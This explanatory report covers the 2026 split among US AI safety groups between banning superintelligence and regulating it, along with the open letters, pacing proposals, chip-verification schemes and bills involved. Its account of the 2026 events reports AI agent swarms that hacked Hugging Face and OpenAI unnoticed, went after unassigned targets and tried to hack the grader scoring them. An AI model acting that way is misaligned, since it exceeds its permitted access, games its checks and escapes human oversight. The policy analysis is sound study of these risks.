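# Ban or Regulate: How AI Safety Groups Divide over Superintelligence, and What the Division Does to Coalitions in Congress

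## The groups, their demands and the terms of the dispute

Advocacy groups that warn of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what to ask of the US Congress. Some want lawmakers to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks, or to halt work on the most capable systems. Others want binding rules on how companies build and release those systems, with safety tests, outside audits, published safety plans and a regulator that can block a dangerous model. "Prohibition camp" and "regulation camp" are convenient names for the two sides, though many groups belong partly to both.

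The dispute dates from 2023 and was mostly an argument among researchers and campaigners until it reached Congress in the second half of 2026. The November midterm elections then gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. The Associated Press, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), saw a new opening for legislation, perhaps with help from sceptical Republicans, but said it would be hard to pass because lawmaking is slow and the president objects to anything that might hinder the industry.

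### The basic terms

There is no agreed test for superintelligence. *Statement on Superintelligence*, a 2025 petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, uses the term for systems that outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". The Institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), says "most cognitive tasks". A law has to pick one definition. A system that out-reasoned every mathematician and programmer but could not run a company might count as superintelligence under the press release's wording but not under the petition's.

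A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so the systems the term covers change every few months. Lawmakers usually define it by the developer's revenue, the model's capabilities, or training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026, for instance, generally sets the threshold for "advanced" AI at 10^25 operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

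Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, with little human involvement. The worry is that each generation could shorten the wait for the next, while the people checking for danger work no faster than before.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or very large damage, and several bills set a numerical threshold for it. Human extinction is the extreme case, but a pathogen designed with an AI model's help or a cyberattack that disables power grids could qualify without threatening the species.

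### Stopping, slowing and setting rules

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from people using "ban", "pause" and "slowdown" interchangeably. The three demands differ in what developers would have to do and in what would end the restriction.

| Demand | What a developer must do | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Not build a named kind of system, such as superintelligence | Never, or when a stated condition holds |
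| Pause | Stop training above a named level for a time | On a date, or after a stated event |
| Freeze | Go no further than today's capability, while existing products stay on the market | Usually left open |
| Pacing | Keep building, but more slowly | The limit stays in place and governs speed |
| Licensing | Get permission before training or release | When the regulator grants the licence |
| Testing and audits | Let evaluators examine the model and, in stricter versions, hold back one that fails | When the model passes |
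| Disclosure | Publish safety plans and report incidents | Nothing stops in the first place |

Real proposals mix these approaches. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", yet his outline for legislation includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successor, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. His outline is a form of pacing that includes a very short pause. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines a ban, a pause and a new regulator.

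The difference between regulating AI and banning it is also smaller than the rhetoric on either side suggests. If a regulator can refuse a licence and no company can meet the standard, the licensing law works as a ban. Campaigners understood this early. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft that Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI co-wrote, combined prohibition and regulation. States would agree not to develop any AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of computing power, and a separate "Danger Threshold" would trigger regulation.

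### Three public texts

The Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) on 22 March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The signers asked every AI lab to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, starting at once and for no less than six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly. The Institute's follow-up, *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), states that this did not mean a ban on all AI research or on products already in use.

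People tend to forget that the rest of the letter reads like a programme for the regulation camp. The signers asked for new regulatory authorities, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, an auditing and certification system, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. They wanted a stop first and then rules, and did not see the two as alternatives.

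The signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, as The Decoder reported in *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio*. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. The labs ignored the request, Gizmodo noted in *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development*, and OpenAI later released GPT-4o and GPT-5. Musk founded his own AI company, xAI.

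On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei all signed this one, as did Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The organisers' announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, noted that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed "but notably not Meta", and CIO Dive found no signers from Amazon or from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models.

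The sentence united so many people because it contains no policy. Signers could agree on the danger and still favour different responses, such as a permanent ban, a licensing agency or more research grants. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, signed in 2023. In October 2026, as MeriTalk reported in *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*, he rejected a slowdown and promoted his own bill, which would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down.

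The Future of Life Institute launched its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". It would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build such systems safely and keep them under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". The statement does not specify who would certify the consensus, how broad it must be, how to measure buy-in, or what legal instrument would impose the prohibition.

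Even supporters disagree about what to call the proposal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a signer, described it in Hardin's release as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* used the word "moratorium" in its heading for the news. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, called it a ban. Russell's reading of the text is defensible, but the prohibition would stand until scientists broadly agree on something they now dispute, which could take a very long time. Both supporters and opponents have treated it as a ban.

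The signers included Hinton, Bengio, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, and Prince Harry and Meghan. The Institute has since posted totals of 71,390 and 134,015 signatures on different pages. Those who did not sign matter more for what followed. The organisers quoted Altman, Amodei, Musk, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, but Gizmodo observed that none of them had signed. Altman and Amodei had previously signed a warning about the danger of extinction, but would not sign a call for a prohibition.

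The Institute published a poll of US adults alongside the launch. Nolan reports that 64% agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation of advanced AI, and 5% supported the unregulated status quo. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, inferred from the last figure that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. This does not follow, because the other 95% include the undecided and people who want modest rules. The overlap between the first two figures is more useful, since at least 37% of the sample must have agreed with both positions.

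### Where the groups stand

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, is at the prohibition end and has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone. Abecassis, of its technical governance team, describes MIRI's request as "an immediate and decisive halt" to advancing the frontier of general AI capabilities, which is a freeze in the terms above. His colleague Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, proposed a treaty under which an international body would monitor AI development, enforce bans on large-scale training and restrict some research.

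In October 2024, the protest movement PauseAI proposed a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control (PauseAI, 2024). By February 2025, it had dropped the reference to GPT-4, which many models had by then overtaken, and was asking for a "temporary pause" on the most powerful general systems (PauseAI, 2025). The group wants the United States, or even California alone, to act right away, though it concedes that no country will hold back for long unless others do the same. Its street presence is small. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimated that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended a March 2026 protest in San Francisco where the founder of PauseAI's US branch spoke.

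ControlAI asks for little besides a global prohibition on superintelligence. It says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025, and it refuses to support policies that do not address the risk of extinction, including moratoriums on data centres. Whether ControlAI is more radical than PauseAI depends on whether one compares how long their restrictions would last or how much they would cover. ControlAI's prohibition would outlast a pause but cover much less. Developers could keep training ordinary frontier models until they approached the prohibited level, whereas PauseAI would immediately stop the leading companies' main work.

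Irreplaceable, which launched on 28 August 2026, takes a similar position but presents it differently. It demands "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown", and puts jobs, children's safety and electricity bills ahead of extinction. The slowdown is stricter than the word suggests, since the group explains it as preventing the development of AI that poses existential risks. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets a goal of binding regulation by January 2030, including "a legal wall" against such systems. *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*, published by Protos, reported that one of Irreplaceable's strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety and that an outside announcement described Irreplaceable as originating there. Protos is openly hostile to the campaign, so its claims about motives deserve caution, but the connection, if right, links groups on opposite sides of the supposed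 divide.

The Future of Life Institute belongs in the middle, despite having organised both the pause letter and the prohibition statement. In October 2023 it joined Encode Justice, a youth-led group now called Encode, in an open letter calling for AI licensing. In February 2026 it announced a multimillion-dollar campaign for state and federal safety rules (*FLI Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*).

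The Alliance for Secure AI, which works mainly with conservatives, leans further towards regulation. In *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*, Shapira interviewed its leaders, Brendan and Randan Steinhauser, and doubted that incremental bills could move fast enough. The couple replied that such bills build the coalition that will eventually regulate superintelligence. They share much of the prohibition camp's fear but disagree with it about which steps should come first.

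The remaining groups seek regulation. Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Center's lobbying arm, sponsored California's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill, which the governor vetoed, would have imposed safety testing and shutdown requirements on developers of the largest models. Americans for Responsible Innovation is the advocacy organisation of Brad Carson, who also co-founded Public First Action. That second group campaigns for AI safety, transparency and stronger oversight, according to Axios in *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). These aims are better evidence of Carson's politics than of Americans for Responsible Innovation's exact demands, but none of them requires anyone to stop building AI.

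"Moderate" and "absolutist" are labels applied by others, as is "doomer", which rivals use as an insult. The New York Times article *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* notes that Sacks has spoken of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". These labels classify people poorly. An AFP guide in The Standard presents Amodei as the best representative of the doomers inside the industry, although he opposes a pause and runs a company that builds frontier models, so the label doesn't distinguish his position from Yudkowsky's.

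Few of the people who ask for rules say that superintelligence is inevitable, though they are also misread as accepting that it is. Most regulation groups believe only that companies will go on building more capable systems for now and that the law should bind them while they do. AFP attributes the belief in technology's inevitability to accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. The newsletter Obsolete, in *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence*, blames the industry for convincing much of Washington that nobody can stop. In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, urged his peers in the industry to rethink the assumption of inevitability, as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

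### The events of 2026

In July 2026, swarms of OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, worked together to hack Hugging Face and OpenAI itself without alerting any human, as Texas Public Radio recounted in *The AI safety debate is confusing*. Campaigners in both camps, who had been forecasting a loss of control, could now point to an actual case, and did. The sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI, who favor regulation, cited hacking of this kind as "a warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

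On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", and the number of signatories passed 1,200 within a day. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026) stressed in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei signed, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the text. Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that OpenAI had helped shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

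The signers were unusually senior but made up a small share of the workforce. They included 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff, according to one count that used LinkedIn headcounts and was reproduced by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Mowshowitz admired the drafting because people could sign without agreeing on how grave the danger is or whether it is time to slow down. Nate Soares of MIRI objected to that vagueness. He called the letter "decent by the standards of 2024" and complained that talk of security measures and oversight makes the problem sound solvable by normal techniques.

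On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Texas Public Radio says the resignation intensified the debate and prompted Amodei and other chief executives to call for a slowdown. It also changed who could get a meeting in Washington. Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes Soares telling the magazine Intelligencer that an appointment with one representative grew to include about six members, who came through the room asking how much time was left and what to do. This is Soares's own recollection, and he has an interest in the story.

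Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, feared human extinction because he had read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares. On 23 September, eight days after campaigners from the left and right met in Washington for the Pro-Human Assembly, he and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, as Roll Call reported in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

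## Why some groups want a ban and others want rules

How much a group fears superintelligence is a poor predictor of what it will ask of Congress. Many people who favor regulation think the technology could kill everyone. They disagree with supporters of a ban on more practical questions, such as whether engineers can make superintelligence safe, what China would do, and whether partial measures help.

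### Tegmark's two camps

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute divides the AI safety community into two camps in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, a forum post promoting the 2025 statement on superintelligence. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members typically argue that superintelligence is inevitable because of capitalism, weak regulation, China or "Moloch" (a nickname for competition that drives everyone to a result nobody wants), so their own company or country should build it first. Camp B opposes the race because it expects the result to be uncontrollable, tyrannical or fatal.

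Tegmark uses the 2025 statement to tell the camps apart, since none of the chief executives of the US frontier companies accepted his invitation to sign it. He says Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding standards like those of the Food and Drug Administration, which keeps a medicine off the market until it has passed clinical trials.

By that policy test, nearly the whole regulation camp belongs in Camp B. The test puts Encode, a sponsor of California's SB 1047, in the same camp as MIRI, which wants a freeze. Tegmark's division separates AI companies from their critics reasonably well, but it does little to distinguish the critics who want a ban from those who want rules.

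The division into camps misplaces people even inside the companies. Amodei shares Camp A's beliefs about rival states and runs a leading developer, yet by November 2026 he was asking for a law with audits and speed limits. An OpenAI employee who replied to Tegmark's post also wanted regulation but would not sign the statement. The employee argued that nobody has defined how work towards superintelligence differs from AI development in general, and that a prohibition would drive companies and governments to work in secret. Another employee, at a company Tegmark does not name, told Tegmark he would sign if he did not fear for his career.

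Other readers complained that the scheme lumps together people who never want superintelligence and people who want to wait until it is safe. Defenders replied that both groups give the same advice for now, since any ban can be lifted later, and that PauseAI considers the more absolute group Stop AI an ally. This reply holds for campaigning, but not once somebody has to write the condition for lifting the ban into law.

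One reader proposed a third group of people who are unsure whether anyone can align superintelligence (get it to pursue the goals its developers intend) or stop the race to build it, and who want both efforts to have enough resources. Another called this group "fake", a respectable cover for people who support racing. But a participant in the same discussion described holding roughly this position. He worked on alignment because he expected attempts to stop the race to fail, and he supported those attempts anyway.

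Two camps are too few because people are answering several questions at once:

1. Could anyone control a superintelligence with methods now in sight?
2. Will somebody build it whatever the United States decides?
3. Could governments check that a rival had really stopped?
4. Should a company or country stop alone?
5. Do partial rules bring a ban closer, or take its place?

People who answer "no" to the first question have reason to want a ban, but they may still settle for rules if they also think that China will keep racing or that nobody can catch violators.

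### Whether anyone could control it

Amodei is the most prominent optimist who takes the danger seriously. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risks depends on how developers build AI, and that with the right choices "we can make them very small". He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz concedes that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but complains that Amodei asserts the rest without arguing for it.

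The optimists' plan, as Mowshowitz describes it, is to keep current models aligned with practical fixes and then have them do the alignment research for their successors. Each generation is supposed to help make the next one trustworthy, but it could instead pass on and enlarge small flaws that nobody noticed in the early models. In *The Curve Bends You*, his account of an October 2026 conference, Mowshowitz writes that some people give this plan a small chance of killing everyone, perhaps 10%, while he and others consider it probably suicidal.

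Much of that gap comes from a disagreement about how much researchers can learn about superintelligence from weaker systems. Yudkowsky holds that developers must get a superintelligence almost exactly right on the first try, because nobody could correct one that went wrong. A critic in the discussion of Tegmark's post found this implausible, since researchers can learn from models that fall just short of superintelligence. Testing and audits are very useful if those lessons carry over to stronger systems, but otherwise a model could pass every test and still be lethal once it is more capable.

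Solving alignment would also not settle who is in charge afterwards. Critics use "handoverism" for the idea that people should eventually let AI systems run things. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, wants humans to keep control by using trusted AI systems to monitor the others and stay ahead of them. Mowshowitz writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that this plan requires a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set one. Mowshowitz concludes that not building superintelligence is the only plan he knows of that avoids both a handover and something at least as bad.

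### Amodei's case for pacing, and Krueger's reply

Amodei had long opposed calls for a pause, but in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for now wanting to slow down. First, he wrote, progress had accelerated sharply since about the summer, mainly because recursive self-improvement was beginning. Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone after targets nobody had assigned to them and had tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. He worried that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

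His remedy has three parts, and companies would keep training models throughout. First, they would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so the evaluators could check how the companies train models and whether they keep their promises. Anthropic immediately committed to doing this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such cooperation difficult. Third, the United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments.

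Amodei also argues that the 2023 pause letter "made little sense" because nobody could have used the extra time. The models of the day had little ability to act coherently in the world or deceive anyone, so studying their alignment was, in his view, like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He believes that today's models are worth studying and that an extra year or two spent on them could greatly reduce the risk.

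This argument leaves out a case for pausing early, when the existing AI model is weak and fairly safe to live with. In the mathematical model of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a pause prolongs the world's exposure to whatever dangers the existing AI model poses, but it can lower the risk afterwards. In one scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds about 0.028 to the measure of exposure and saves about 0.201 later. A pause that begins in month 12.8 leaves the total risk unchanged, and any later pause raises it.

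The scenario is simplified, so month 12.8 is not a forecast of a real date. The result also assumes that an advance made twice as fast is twice as dangerous. If danger rises more steeply than that, a developer rushing to catch up after the pause could cancel the benefit. This is a version of the "compute overhang" objection, that chips pile up while training is stopped and progress then jumps when it resumes.

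In the November sequel, Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a stop altogether. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible. He also thinks delay would lead to more deaths. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express that "regulation is not enough". He wants "an immediate, indefinite, international moratorium on frontier AI development". Krueger was answering a question about whether rules could catch up with the technology, and he did not address Amodei's proposals one by one. Amodei thinks capabilities can keep growing if evaluators and safety research keep up, while Krueger thinks the growth itself is the danger and has to stop, however carefully companies manage it.

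Krueger says "international" to try to deal with a rival who keeps racing, but rivals may not agree. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's slowdown on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. This lends the Global Times' reading some support.

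Competition between companies works in a similar way. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed an industry-wide slowdown, saying that companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe. The AI employees who signed the July letter, whose text Mowshowitz reproduced, wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. They also asked for pacing tools, which implies that everyone might still slow down together. Whether superintelligence is inevitable therefore depends partly on whether companies and countries can be inspected to confirm that they have slowed down.

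### Inference-only chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper proposing a hardware solution to the inspection problem. Two of them, statistician William Fithian and philosopher Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, explained the plan in an interview with Nautilus. They call it a "hardwired" pause, which might last ten years.

The idea relies on the difference between training a model and running a finished one, which engineers call inference. Training needs certain operations that inference can do without. Factories would stop making chips that can do both and instead make inference-only chips, which restrict those operations. The new chips would efficiently run models that answer users' questions but would be practically useless for training a successor, whether by people or by an existing AI system. Manufacturers could also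 design them to run only models that had passed safety standards. In a Mint op-ed, *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen mention chips with an approved model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, built into the hardware. As the new chips became plentiful, governments would retire the old ones.

A few governments could enforce this because so few companies make the necessary equipment. The Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the most advanced chips, and it relies on one German firm, Zeiss, for their mirrors. PauseAI's *Building the pause button* makes the same argument and adds that ASML's machines have remote kill switches.

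Cheating would also have to happen on a huge scale to matter. Fithian estimates that training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. The op-ed argues that a government trying to go well beyond that model in secret would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince everyone that the chips were being used for ordinary inference. Companies also leave records when they buy chips and write them off against tax. Fithian says that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

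Other proposals would leave ordinary chips in place and monitor their use. The blogger Scott Alexander compares this with how the United States controls addictive medicines. His Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends a scheme in which chip factories, buyers and data centres register and submit to inspection, and either China or the United States could eventually halt the chips remotely. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes American and Chinese inspectors working inside AI companies, with access to staff messages, code and records of computer use.

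Better engineering may not fix one weakness of monitoring. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that an agreement can collapse merely because a government thinks its rival could fool the monitors. The last resort would then be to disconnect the chips and let foreign inspectors confirm that the chips have no power, which would also end the income from running existing models. Inference-only chips would preserve that income, which is probably their main political attraction.

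The proposal has serious limits, and Fithian and Holliday acknowledge several of them. They study only a case in which the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can be sure the other will too. Imposing a pause on an unwilling superpower would be much harder. The tools for verifying that existing chips are not training new models are unfinished, and those chips would remain in use while factories switched to the new hardware. So in its first years the hardwired pause would depend on the monitoring that the new hardware is supposed to make less important. Holliday thinks the hardest part may be political will.

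Any such agreement also weakens over time. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), computing power keeps growing even while both sides honour a pause, so a country that later cheats in secret can reach the frontier where development stopped sooner than it could have at the start. Ending production of training-capable chips addresses this problem directly, but it does not prevent better training methods, which would let a cheat do more with the same chips. The op-ed admits that the length of the pause depends on these methods. The level at which governments set the limit also matters. *AI breakout time* argues that the more capable the permitted models are, the more they can help a cheat build the next one, and the less time inspectors have to notice. That favours stopping early over waiting until systems are close to being dangerous.

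### Whether to stop alone

If China refuses to sign a chip agreement, Holliday thinks the United States could still pause by itself for a while, which might make China interested in signing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts a temporary domestic pause first on its list of options because it is simple to enforce. The government could, for example, require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. But in the modelling in *Agreements Have a Clock*, when the trailing country keeps racing, some domestic limits lower the chance that the leading country causes a catastrophe while raising the chance of one worldwide. Holliday hopes the trailing country would not keep racing.

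In the autumn of 2026, this question divided two bloggers who both want a global pause. Alexander's post "Against SURA" attacked a position he called "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He defined a supporter as someone who believes that a company worried about alignment must stop even if its competitors won't, that its employees should quit even if they work on safety, and that a worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if China keeps racing. Mowshowitz wrote a long reply that summarised Alexander's case before answering it.

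In that summary, Alexander sorts possible futures into two plans. Plan A, a global pause, is named after an AI Futures Project proposal in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Plan C covers every other future, in which the race continues and survival depends on how well the companies handle alignment.

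Alexander mainly argues that actions that help Plan A can hurt Plan C. A pause needs public alarm, informed politicians and verification technology, whereas a continuing race goes better if people who care about alignment work at the leading companies. If they all resign, their less worried colleagues will complete the work without them. Mowshowitz accepts that such trade-offs exist but thinks Alexander sees some where there are none. He says that raising awareness and persuading companies to care about alignment both help under either plan. He thinks Plan C would suffer if everyone followed SURA to the letter, but he is less sure that a few more resignations or louder demands would hurt it, and he expects reasonable versions of these to help even Plan C.

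Alexander next argues that Plan A probably won't happen, so much of humanity's hope lies in Plan C, and the right strategy is to push for Plan A while preparing for Plan C. Mowshowitz calls the importance of Plan C Alexander's strongest point, and he agrees that the world as a whole should work on both plans. But he denies that every person or group has to. He seems right, because a movement can cover both possibilities with some members who campaign only for a stop and others who work only on safety inside companies, as long as they do not wreck each other's work.

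They also disagree about whether SURA helps its own cause: Alexander thinks it hurts the chances of a pause, while Mowshowitz thinks a bit more of it would improve them. Mowshowitz says that people who quit the labs and raise the alarm "obviously" get results. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which had led to access in Washington a few weeks earlier, supports his view, but one striking case doesn't show what a hundred resignations would do.

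Alexander says that SURA only makes sense to people who accept some mix of four claims: that alignment is nearly hopeless during a race, that racing is wrong whatever the consequences, that racing uses up valuable time, and that resignations help. Mowshowitz answers that SURA might be a good idea even if all four were false. He is unsure about the first. He agrees that building something that might kill everyone is wrong, although he does not normally reason from fixed duties. He rejects Alexander's comparison between working on such a system and paying to use one. He accepts the claims about time and resignations and wants to discuss how much they are worth. He also disputes Alexander's premise that there is a consensus for SURA among rationalists and effective altruists, the communities from which much of the AI safety movement came. He says that even the weak version is a minority view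 there.

An exchange between Alexander and Oliver Habryka, which Mowshowitz reproduces, gets closer to the real disagreement. Alexander estimated that a "really good" version of the no-pause plan would have a better than 90% chance of working. He put the overall risk of doom at 25% and guessed that a really good plan would cut it to a little under half of that. Habryka thought it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment alone with a lead of six to twelve months. Someone who accepts Alexander's estimate would therefore see a lot to lose in a campaign that weakens the careful companies, while someone who agrees with Habryka would see little.

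### A break-even calculation

A small calculation shows how much depends on these estimates. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

Let p be the chance of a negotiated pause, a the chance of a good outcome if the pause happens, and c the chance of a good outcome if it doesn't. The overall chance of a good outcome is pa + (1 − p)c. Now suppose that a louder campaign raises the chance of a pause to p′ but also lowers the chance of success without one to c′, perhaps because careful people leave the labs. The new total is p′a + (1 − p′)c′. Subtracting the old total from the new one shows that the campaign pays only if

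(p′ − p)(a − c) > (1 − p′)(c − c′).

The left side is the extra chance of a pause multiplied by how much a pause would improve the outcome. The right side is the chance that there is still no pause, multiplied by the damage done in that case. With a = 0.9, c = 0.5, p = 0.10 and p′ = 0.15, the left side is 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02.

| Case | Right side | Overall chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No louder campaign | – | 0.540 |
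| Louder campaign, c′ = 0.48 | 0.85 × 0.02 = 0.0170 | 0.543 |
| Louder campaign, c′ = 0.47 | 0.85 × 0.03 = 0.0255 | 0.5345 |

The campaign gains slightly if the no-pause figure is 0.48 and loses if it is 0.47, with the break-even point near 0.476. Raising the probability of a pause by half would be a remarkable achievement, but the campaign would still do net harm if it lowered the no-pause figure by two and a half percentage points. A pause remains unlikely even after the campaign succeeds, so any damage to the no-pause world applies in 85% of cases.

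The prohibition camp would dispute the value of c, the chance of surviving a race. If c is only 0.1, the same campaign can cut it nearly in half, to about 0.053, before doing net harm. Alexander's figures imply a higher c. If a 25% risk of doom means a 75% chance of a good outcome, and p and a stay as above, c is about 0.73, and the campaign can lower it by only about one percentage point before doing net harm.

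The regulation camp would more likely question the increase from 0.10 to 0.15. If extreme demands alienate politicians, p′ falls below p, and the campaign can help only by making the race safer. Mowshowitz could answer that c′ may well be higher than c, since public alarm also pushes companies to be careful. If so, any campaign that does not reduce the chance of a pause is worthwhile. Someone worried about a compute overhang would assign a lower value to a, because a pause that ends in a sprint may not be worth 0.9.

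### Whether rules lead to a ban

Amodei would probably object that this set-up allows only a pause or a race. Rules and pacing lie between the two and are meant to raise c. The prohibition camp's question is whether they also raise p.

A ban and a serious licensing regime need many of the same tools. To stop a forbidden training run, a government has to know where the chips are and what companies are doing with them. Chip registers and embedded evaluators would help it find out. The Steinhausers' case for incremental bills is a political version of this argument. The AI Futures Project would instead start with a pause, as a stopgap until rules are ready that let training resume. Tegmark also wants agreement on a ban first. He compares superintelligence with child pornography, where, he says, broad agreement on a ban came before legislators worked out the exact definitions.

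The opposite fear is that rules make the race to superintelligence seem acceptable. A commenter on Tegmark's post argued that even alignment research can serve as cover for racing. Mowshowitz has a related complaint about Amodei's "race to the top", the idea that competitors will copy the safety practices of a careful leading company. He says Anthropic's example also draws competitors into a faster race towards superintelligence, and that its idea of the top is "still woefully inadequate".

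Amodei presents his principles for legislation as a minimum that lawmakers can add to. He considers a stop undesirable, so he presumably doesn't want those additions to end in a ban. A prohibition group that supports the same audits would be hoping for a later law that he opposes. The design of the law probably matters more than either side's intentions. A later Congress could tighten a licensing law into a ban, but a law that only requires companies to publish their safety plans creates no power for it to tighten. Members who voted for such a law could still tell voters that they had dealt with AI.

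## What the competing bills would do

The bill to ban superintelligence would also create a regulator, and some of the milder bills would let an official stop a model. The bills differ mainly in when the government could intervene and how much it would have to prove first.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar introduced this bill on 23 September 2026. The Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints their press release from that day. MeriTalk dates the introduction to 3 September, but that day's release, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, announced only "forthcoming legislation". Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* gives the bill's numbers as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. *Priorities And Prospects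 For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, names Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, as a cosponsor. Both versions were still in committee in November.

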